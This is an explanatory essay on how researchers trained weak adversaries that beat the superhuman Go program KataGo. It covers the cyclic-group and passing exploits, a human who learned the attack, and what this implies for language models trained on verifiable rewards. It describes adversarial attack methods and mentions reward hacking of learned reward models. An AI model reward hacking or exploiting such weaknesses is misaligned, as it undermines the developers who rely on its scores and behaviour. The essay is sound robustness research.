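# Superhuman capability without adversarial robustness: what Go programs suggest about training on verifiable rewards

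## What are win signals, verifiable rewards and adversarial robustness?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, its results are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or a rule that a computer can apply exactly. In a board game, the rules determine who won, and a program trained only on that result learns from a win signal. Developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, in a similar way, using problems whose answers software can check. This software, called a verifier, may use an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker, and the score it returns is a verifiable reward.

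Programs trained on wins play the board game Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built an opponent that loses to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. KataGo had superb average-case performance (results against the opponents it ordinarily meets) but poor adversarial robustness (results against opponents chosen to make it fail). If an exact reward produces competence where training explores but gives little assurance of it elsewhere, then language models trained on verifiable rewards should have similar weaknesses.

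### The rules of Go, in brief

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, but a player can capture them. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it, horizontally or vertically. Stones of the same colour on neighbouring points form a string and share their liberties; diagonal contact does not count. A player captures a string by filling its last liberty, and the whole string is then removed from the board. Players call one string, or several close together, a group.

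The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains that a group is permanently safe, or alive, if it has two separate eyes, which are empty spaces it encloses. A player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. To capture a group with two eyes, the opponent would have to fill both, and the first of those moves is illegal. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes and living enemy stones have cut it off and surrounded it. It still stands on the board, but its owner cannot save it. Much of the skill of Go lies in judging early which groups will live. A string can also loop around other stones to form a cyclic group, the rare shape that the attack on KataGo exploited.

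Human players usually pass before making the last captures and agree on which stones are dead. A computer needs a scoring rule that doesn't depend on agreement. *The game of Go*, by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, gives one that fits in ten lines. The game ends after two consecutive passes. Each player then scores one point for every stone of their own on the board and one for every empty point that connects, through adjacent empty points, only to their own stones. Dead stones count for their owner unless the opponent has captured them or both players agree to remove them. A short program can apply this rule to any final position, so the win signal is exact. KataGo trained under these rules.

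### Training on wins

The standard recipe comes from AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied to chess, shogi and Go. It starts from a neural network with random parameters and no knowledge of the game beyond the rules. Training then repeats a loop:

1. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability *p* for each possible move, and a number *v* that estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
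2. A search improves on these first guesses. From the current position the program plays out many short continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, that have led to positions with a high *v*, and that it has so far tried seldom. The number of positions it examines before a move is its visits. The share of visits that each move collects, written π, is normally a better guide to the right move than *p*.
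3. The program plays both sides of a whole game this way, choosing its moves according to π. This is self-play.
4. The rules give the result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
5. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss *l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖², where the sum runs over the moves.
6. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The first term of the loss pulls the estimate *v* towards the game's result. For a position the network rated at +0.6, the squared error is 2.56 if the player goes on to lose and 0.16 if the player wins. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits the search gave each move. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.30 and the search spent 600 of its 800 visits on it, the target becomes 0.75, and the network will learn to rate that move higher before any search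 begins. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

The only exact quantity in this loop is *z*. The visit shares π are estimates because they depend on *v*, which earlier results shaped. The exact signal is also sparse. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator pointed out that a game gives plenty of feedback on whether particular moves worked but only one final signal about who won, so the part of the network that predicts the winner learns slowly and from noisy data.

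The programs still became very strong. AlphaZero overtook DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo Lee after eight hours of training on Go. KataGo uses the same training loop with far less computing power. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reports that KataGo surpassed the final version of ELF OpenGo, a rival program, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. ELF OpenGo had needed thousands for two weeks.

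But such a program trains on only a tiny fraction of the game. AlphaZero's training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, including repeats. Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, and the program's own play largely determines which of them appear in training. Silver and his co-authors added random noise to the move probabilities to make the program explore, which increases the number of different positions it encounters but not by an order of magnitude. Coverage, meaning the range of situations and behaviours that training samples often enough for the program to learn from them, is therefore always partial, and a strong player is one that generalises well from it.

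### Training on checked answers

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for a variant that replaces the reward model with a verification function. This function gives a fixed reward for verifiably correct answers and no reward for any others.

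The best-known large application of verifiable rewards is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training in detail. For each question with a known answer, the model writes 16 attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer. In mathematics, the verifier reads the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box, and compares it with the key. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. Each attempt gets 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. DeepSeek also added a reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between the right tags, but no one scores the reasoning itself. An update then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

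How much more or less likely depends on the attempt's advantage, which most developers now compute by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This method first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned reward model still supplied the scores; a verifier's 1s and 0s fit the same formula. For attempt *i* in a group with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G:

Aᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

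If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. The update applies an attempt's advantage to every token (roughly, every word fragment) in it, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning reinforces the bad reasoning too. One further term limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, and another penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

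| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate varies with the size of the group and with how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that computation would change +1.73 to +1.62. With either divisor, the pattern described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) holds: questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right produce the largest advantages.

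The top row, where all eight attempts fail, matters most for what follows. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) In *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this as a basic limitation of the method: optimisation stalls when the model cannot find a single correct solution. The reward can only sort what the model already produces, though researchers disagree about how much this limits training in practice.

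### Why developers want exact rewards

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning that used no human-written solutions. Its developers avoided human examples because, they argued, these limit a model to the level of its teachers and may steer it away from better methods that people do not use. They also avoided learned reward models because, in their experience, a model trained long enough against one finds outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

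DeepSeek could not avoid the second problem in the finished product. DeepSeek-R1, the version for general use, also needed to write well and refuse harmful requests. No verifier exists for either, so the company trained reward models for them. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and the company used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

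*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that machines trained on exact rewards are poised to surpass people on any task that a verifier can evaluate, however hard the task is for humans. This training is a proposed way past the limits of human raters, who can grade only what they can follow. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also claims that such rewards are reliable, stating, "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." Go is a good place to look for problems with the idea that better verifiers will make systems trustworthy as well as capable, because its verifier has been perfect from the start.

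### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Let *R*(*P*, *x*) be the score of a system *P* on an input *x*. Average-case performance is the expected value of *R*(*P*, *x*) when *x* comes from some ordinary distribution, such as the exam questions in a benchmark or the games on a Go server. Worst-case performance is the minimum of *R*(*P*, *x*) over all inputs an attacker could choose. A system that fails on one input in a million has an average of 99.9999% and a worst case of zero, and testing on random inputs will usually miss the failure.

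In a two-player game the opponent takes the place of the input, and game theory has an exact measure. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it in terms of the best response, the opponent that does most damage to a given fixed player. Let *u*(*P*, *Q*) be the expected result of player *P* against opponent *Q*, and let *V* be the value of the game, i.e., the result that *P*'s side would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

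exploitability(*P*) = *V* − min over all *Q* of *u*(*P*, *Q*)

averaged over the two sides that *P* might play. A perfect player scores zero. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and let the player take Black and White equally often. Perfect play on both sides then averages ½, so exploitability runs from 0 to ½. If some opponent wins 97% of such games, it holds the player to 0.03, and the player's exploitability is at least 0.47.

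Nobody can compute a Go program's true worst-case performance, because the calculation would have to cover the entire tree of possible games. Researchers can instead freeze the program under attack, the victim, and train a second program, the adversary, to beat it. With the victim fixed, training the adversary is an ordinary learning problem. The adversary's win rate is a lower bound on how often the victim can be beaten, since a better adversary may exist. A successful attack therefore establishes a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the search was not thorough enough.

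Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. To separate the two, they suggest also measuring the effort it takes to learn the winning line. Wang and colleagues likewise tracked how much compute the adversary used alongside its win rate. They also wanted a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and the ordinary player beats the adversary. Without this cycle, the adversary might just be a stronger Go program.

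Self-play left such circles even though idealised versions of it provably converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, and a program that always faces an opponent as good as itself seems likely to meet its own weaknesses eventually. RLVR has no comparable guarantee even in theory. GRPO maximises an average over questions drawn from a training set, and no part of the training process searches for questions that the model will get wrong.

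### The argument in five premises

The inference from Go to language models can now be set out in steps.

1. **The signal is exact.** The rules of Go, or a verifier, return the right score for every finished game or answer.
2. **It reaches only what training samples.** Positions that never arise, and answers that the model never tries, receive no score.
3. **Ability outside that range need not follow.** A system may generalise correctly beyond its training, but the reward does nothing to ensure it.
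4. **An optimizer can find the gap.** Someone who searches for failures, with enough access to the system, will find inputs that random testing misses.
5. **Language models trained on verifiable rewards are trained in a relevantly similar way.**

Therefore such models should be expected to combine high average-case performance with weaknesses that a determined adversary can find.

The second premise is stronger than the first because it is close to a description of how the algorithms work. The first is safe to assume for Go and, within limits, for proof checkers, which certify that a proof establishes the stated theorem but not that the statement is what its author meant. It is weaker for code. DeepSeek's verifier ran programs on predefined test cases, and a program can pass all of those and still fail on other inputs. To the extent that the signal is inexact, a language model has a source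 of failure that the Go programs did not have, and the argument from Go does not bear on it.

The third premise, that generalisation beyond the training data "need not" happen, is true but too weak to support the conclusion. Nearly every position in the middle of a Go game is new to the program, yet it plays most of them superbly, so it usually does generalise. The premise also doesn't identify where generalisation will fail. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that some serious gaps survive any realistic amount of training. KataGo is one clear example. We would need to know what caused its weakness to tell whether it reflects something general about training on exact rewards or something particular to Go and the networks that play it.

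How much the fourth premise matters depends on the attacker's computing power and access to the model. The attack on KataGo used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the attackers could query its network as often as they liked. The result may not carry over to an attacker who has a small budget and sees only a model's replies.

Most of the dispute will be over the fifth. The two procedures do resemble each other, since both sample from the current system, score only the end result and reinforce whatever scored well. But a Go program learns everything from its reward, while a language model starts with extensive knowledge from pretraining. The Go program also trains against an opponent, while the language model trains on a list of questions. And a deployed model has usually had several kinds of training. DeepSeek-R1's harmlessness came in part from a reward model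 fitted to 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe, so when a user talks it into giving dangerous instructions, the behavior that fails is one that no verifier scored. A closer match to the KataGo result would be a mathematics problem that seems well within the model's ability but that someone constructed to make the model get it wrong.

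## How did a weak player beat superhuman Go programs?

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since self-play should already have taught it to counter easy tricks. They reasoned that if even KataGo had a serious weakness, a wide range of other systems probably would too.

### What the attackers could see and do

A threat model sets out what an attacker knows and can do. Here the attackers could give KataGo's neural network any board position and read its outputs, but they could not see its parameters. Anyone who can run their own copy of a Go program has this much access. KataGo's network was also frozen, so it could not learn from its defeats. During a game, the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

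Wang and colleagues trained the adversary with a modified version of AlphaZero's training loop. The adversary played against KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and it learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and used about one forty-eighth of the computation per position. The researchers started it from random parameters, hoping it would learn to find weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player.

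The search needed a change too. When an AlphaZero-style program looks ahead, it repeatedly follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V̄(*c*) + α · *p*(*c*) · √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*))

where V̄(*c*) is the average estimated result over the positions examined after *c*, *p*(*c*) is the network's probability for *c*, *N* is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, *n*(*c*) is the number examined after *c*, and α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns it applies the same rule from the opponent's side. That makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy. Against KataGo it would mean predicting a very strong player's replies with a weak player's network.

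The modified search keeps this rule for the adversary's own turns. On KataGo's turns, it draws a move at random from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives. Suppose only one reply saves KataGo from a trap. A search that assumes good play will find that reply and abandon the trap. If KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 2%, the trap works in 98% of the modified search's draws, so the search rates it highly.

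This models KataGo exactly only when KataGo plays without search, taking its moves straight from its network. A more faithful version reruns KataGo's whole search at each of its turns. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that means evaluating about 2.5 million positions per move, so Wang and colleagues used the less computationally demanding version for their main results.

A random network loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has as little to learn from as a language model that fails all eight attempts at a problem. Timbers and colleagues appear to have run into the same problem in chess. Their adversary learned to beat a replica of AlphaZero that was early in its training, at 50,000 steps, but not one trained for 100,000 steps or more. They suspected that the adversary never got a first win to learn from, so its failure is poor evidence that the later replica was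 robust.

Wang and colleagues got around the problem with a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's developers publish snapshots of its network from throughout its training. The adversary started against a weak snapshot and moved to the next when it won more than half its games. Once the adversary reached the strongest network, KataGo began to search as well, with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. For most of these later steps, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to move on. It also learned from games it lost, because it used KataGo's network design, which includes extra outputs that learn from any finished game, such as a prediction of who will own each point at the end.

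### The passing trick

Training the first successful adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search, a setting in which the network is roughly as strong as a top-100 European player.

The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board, drops a few stones into KataGo's area and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game. A human would call the stray stones dead and give KataGo an easy win. But KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules removes only stones that an algorithm can prove dead, and these stay on the board because they could have lived if KataGo had never answered them. The empty areas around them therefore touch both colours and count for neither player,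 while the adversary's corner counts in full, so the adversary wins.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points. One move later, it lost by an average of 86 points.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit because it works only under computer scoring. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) reply that KataGo has no inherent notion of how people play, so its immunity under human rules is largely luck. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass in a more human way, so it lost under the rules it was configured to use. Those rules were the most common set in its training, though KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated their share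 at between a few per cent and 20%.

A better reason to discount the trick is that it fails once KataGo does a modest amount of search. At 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search in full. At 32 visits, it could no longer win. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, so the passing trick never beat a superhuman player.

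Timbers and colleagues had found a similar flaw in 2020, when they trained an adversary against their AlphaZero replica in Go. The adversary did not pass until the board was almost full. Then both sides passed, and the replica lost a game that its network had rated a certain win. When the replica used more search, the adversary took longer to learn the exploit but still learned it. Wang and colleagues cite the study's final version, in which the adversary won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits. Their estimates of the replica's strength at 800 visits range from the world's top 300 to slightly better than any human.

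### The patch and the second exploit

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it could no longer lose. This barely affected its strength. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version.

But the patch created a new weakness. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. A player with no other useful move should therefore pass. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it played into the seki and lost its stones. In a side experiment, an adversary that started from the parameters of an early KataGo network learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It beat the patched program but lost to the original.

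Training for the main attack started again from a random network. At first the adversary's wins followed no consistent strategy. After about 220 million training steps, it was leading KataGo to build a large group with few liberties and then capturing it. This worked well against KataGo without search, but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps onwards, its main strategy was to capture a large cyclic group. Near the end of training, it was creating cyclic groups whose capture was too many moves ahead for KataGo's search to find.

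Training this adversary took 2,223 V100 days, compared with at least 15,881 for KataGo, which is where the 14% figure comes from. Some accounts give 8% of the compute and a 94% win rate, but those figures are for an earlier snapshot. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Each game took a lot of compute late in the curriculum because KataGo was searching so many positions.

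### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, analysed a typical win. KataGo played Black, with the passing patch and 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

The adversary plays poorly from the start. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in KataGo's place would also be well ahead. At move 20 the adversary begins to build a small, square group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by any normal judgement. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.

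At move 74 the adversary starts using the apparently dead stones. Over about the next hundred moves, it gradually surrounds the black stones in the top left. Those black stones now form a closed loop around the small white group, with more white stones outside the loop.

Until White's move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the loop and its huge lead with one straightforward move. Pelrine thought even someone who had been playing for a few months might have found it, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save the loop or recover from losing it, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

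KataGo's estimates in such games follow a pattern. For most of the game its network typically gives it a better than 99% chance of winning, and the figure then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly first. The adversary's own estimates change more slowly and are less confident. The program that is about to lose is therefore the more certain of the two, and anyone relying on KataGo's stated confidence for a warning would get it too late. (Why a loop of stones should upset the network's judgement is a matter for the next section.)

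### How much does search help?

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. Wang and colleagues report these results for the finished version:

| KataGo's search per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
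| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but inefficiently. It still loses most of its games when search increases from 4,096 visits to 10 million, which takes more than 2,400 times as much work. A single move then takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The team also tested whether more search would correct individual mistakes. They took ten positions from KataGo's games against an earlier version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win, and it had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. Mistakes against the finished adversary were harder to correct. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using 1 million visits, it still preferred a losing move after 1 billion visits.

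Training against deeper search seems to have taught the adversary to set up the capture further ahead. In 25 of its wins against a low-search KataGo, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it. In 25 wins against a KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. The two extra moves matter because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each one.

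The adversary's win rates give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which can be at most 0.5. At 4,096 visits the bound is 0.973 − 0.5, or about 0.47, if the adversary played each colour equally often in the 1,000 games. (The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows it winning with each colour.) At 10 million visits the bound is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, but the adversary played only 50 games. Its 36 wins are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 58% to 83%, so the bound could be as low as 0.08. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads at once in those games to finish in reasonable time, which tends to make it somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on a single thread.

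### The adversary loses to beginners

The adversary plays Go very badly. A Go novice on the research team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The team then put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public in a month and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

The adversary predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which may have put it at a disadvantage in these games. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of people would have helped much, because the adversary transfers poorly even from one KataGo network to another.

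These results complete the cycle that Wang and colleagues were looking for, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The evidence that KataGo beats professionals was partly indirect when the paper appeared. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo. From comparisons like this, Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's Elo rating at 512 visits at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human. With that gap, the human would be expected to win about 2% of games.

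But Elo ratings place every player on a single scale, and the estimate assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one. The adversary violates this assumption because it beats KataGo but loses to weaker players. A rating can still summarise how KataGo does against its usual opponents, though it would badly mispredict a game against the adversary.

### Other programs and human imitators

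Wang and colleagues tested whether the exploit was specific to KataGo by playing the adversary against two other superhuman programs. They gave it no further training, and it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These win rates are low, but the adversary loses to novices, and even the best human players almost never beat either program.

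Wu later tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third independent program, MiniGo, on positions by hand, and all three badly misjudged cyclic groups. Wu attributed most of the difference in win rates to the adversary having trained against KataGo and not against the others. That seems right, since people who learned the idea were able to adapt it.

Pelrine, whom Gleave and colleagues describe as an amateur, was the first weak player to beat superhuman Go programs. Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then played without a computer's help. The attacker makes a small group and lets the program surround it, so that the program's stones join in a loop. The attacker then surrounds the loop loosely from outside and closes in before the program defends. Meanwhile, the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

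With this plan Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on KGS. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Pelrine even gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and then nine extra stones on the board before play started, and won each time. A human professional with nine extra stones would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program.

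Pelrine's wins matter more than the adversary's for judging how serious the weakness is, because they show that an attacker doesn't need an exact sequence of moves or access to the program's network during the game. But someone had to discover the idea first. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it for analysis, yet according to the paper, nobody was known to have exploited either flaw. An optimizer found the attack over a million games, and a person could then learn it from the game records.

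### What does "superhuman" mean, then?

The version of KataGo that Pelrine faced was superhuman in the sense that it could outplay the best people in ordinary games, but not in the sense that no person could reliably beat it.

In the online discussion where Wu reported the tests of other programs, a commenter questioned whether people had really beaten KataGo. The commenter argued that if someone could query a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a line of play that defeats him, it would be doubtful that they had beaten him. This is a fair point about who deserves the credit, but KataGo has the weakness either way, and once the idea is known, other people can use it without any queries.

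The Carlsen example raises a harder problem for comparing people with programs, because nobody can freeze a champion and play a million games against the copy. We therefore don't know how exploitable the best humans would be under the same treatment. The experiments show only that people see through this particular trap, and they may have others. But people have the clear advantage of learning between games. A professional who lost a large group this way would be unlikely to lose another 13 in the next 14 games, as JBXKata005 did.

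In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he received a two-stone handicap. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) that draws on South Korea's Yonhap agency, covers the final game. Two stones are a large advantage at this level, so Shin started that game about 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. But few in the Go world had expected him to win the match, because KataGo had won overwhelmingly in earlier games against professionals with the same handicap.

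Shin lost the first game badly. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, describes how he won the second by 4.5 points. He chose a long, complicated opening sequence, Mi Yuting's flying dagger, because it settles a large part of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. He had five hours, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo, describes this as the first win by any professional over KataGo in an official game. Two days later Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points, mostly by avoiding fights and keeping secure territory.

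Neither win seems to have involved the cyclic exploit. Wang and colleagues list the flying dagger among the openings that Go programs have handled badly, but KataGo's developers had already added many of its variations to the training, and Shin's stated plan was to protect his lead. The match is therefore evidence about KataGo's average-case strength, and it shows that the best player in the world, with time to think and a two-stone start, can now win some games against it. Pelrine's games measured something other than average-case strength. Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo program nine stones and won, though the program used a network that predated KataGo's training on cyclic positions.

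## Why did self-play leave the weakness in place?

KataGo's reward came from the rules of Go, which correctly scored any game that a player won after capturing a cyclic group. The usual explanation for the weakness is therefore that KataGo learned from games against itself, which rarely contained the relevant positions. This is largely right but incomplete, because people also see very few cyclic groups and still learn to handle them.

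### What a rare mistake costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a fight over a large cyclic group decides one self-play game in 100,000, and that KataGo misjudges every such fight. According to KataGo's training website, volunteers have produced about 106 million training games since November 2020. At the assumed rate, these fights would have decided about 1,000 of those games.

If a new version of the network judged cyclic fights perfectly but was otherwise identical, it could gain only the games against the old version that such fights decide. Its win rate would therefore rise by at most 0.001 percentage points. The gain would be closer to half that, because two copies with the same flaw already split these games. Even a gain of 0.001 percentage points would be almost impossible to detect, because the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.5/√*n* after *n* games, which falls to 0.001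 percentage points only after 2.5 billion games.

Training reduces the average loss over all positions rather than optimizing the win rate directly. In AlphaZero's loss, a network that rates a position at +0.98 and then loses has a squared error of 3.92, close to the maximum of 4. But such large errors barely affect the average if they are rare enough. Suppose the loop occurs in one game in 100,000 and affects 50 of that game's 250 positions, and that the squared error on ordinary positions averages 0.5. The misjudged positions are then one in 500,000 and contribute about 0.0016% of the total error. Almost any small improvement in ordinary play reduces the loss by more than correcting them would.

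The expected share of games lost to a mistake is *f* × *e*, where *f* is how often the situation arises and *e* is how often the mistake then decides the game. In the example, *f* is 1/100,000 in self-play. An opponent who can force a cyclic fight every time raises *f* to 1, and KataGo, with the same network, then loses nearly every game to the same mistake. This is how a flaw too small to show up in KataGo's rating could let the adversary win more than 95% of its games.

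Self-play may also hide the mistake when a loop does occur. The result can contradict KataGo's estimate that the loop is safe only if the opponent captures it. But the opponent is a copy of KataGo that also rates the loop as safe, so it is unlikely to spend dozens of moves surrounding it. If the loop survives, the result seems to confirm the estimate. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck with a bad way of judging groups.

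The true frequency of large loops is uncertain. In an online discussion of the attack, Wu estimated that they probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting loops that are safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A rate below 0.1% could still mean as many as 57,000 such games among the 57 million that KataGo had played when Wang and colleagues attacked it.

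Wu's best evidence that the real number was much lower comes from a change in training. After KataGo's developers set a few tenths of a percent of self-play games to start from cyclic positions, many of the network's evaluations changed dramatically within two months. If loops had been nearly that common before, the network should already have been learning about them. This is also the most direct evidence for the coverage explanation, because the developers changed which positions KataGo trained on but not the reward.

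### Why the convergence proofs don't apply

Some idealised forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. The standard example, which Wang and colleagues cite, is fictitious play, described by George Brown in 1951. Rock-paper-scissors shows how fictitious play differs from playing against the latest copy of oneself.

A rock-paper-scissors program might play the same move in every game and train only to beat its most recent version. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, so a chart of its progress would look excellent. But some opponent can also beat each version in every game, so the program's exploitability stays at ½, the worst possible value.

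In fictitious play, the program responds to all of its past moves instead. After it has played rock and paper once each, its best reply is paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. As paper becomes more common in the history, scissors becomes the best reply, and later rock. The share of each move approaches one third, and nobody can exploit a player who picks each move at random with equal probability.

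The proof assumes that the program finds the best reply among all possible strategies at every step. KataGo's search mostly explores moves that its network already rates highly, so it is unlikely to find a plan that involves a hundred apparently bad moves before it succeeds. The proof also requires the program to give all its past play equal weight, but KataGo learns from a sliding window of recent positions. For the network that Wang and colleagues attacked, the window held about 68 million of the 2.9 billion positions in its training data, or 2.3%, by the formula that Tseng and colleagues give.

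Even when its conditions hold, the proof concerns the average over the whole history of play, in the limit of endless play, but a Go program plays with its latest network after a finite amount of training. In practice, as Wang and colleagues point out, self-play tends to find the easy exploits and train them away. The remaining weaknesses are therefore mostly ones that self-play has trouble reaching, and a program's record against itself doesn't show how serious they are.

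### Does strong play leave less room for circles?

Another theoretical argument also suggests that a very strong program should be safe. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in games like Go form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in circles, as rock, paper and scissors do. The shape is wide in the middle, where styles of play matter a lot, and narrow near its upper end, where the more skilful player simply wins. If so, circles might trouble self-play early in training but should fade as the program improves.

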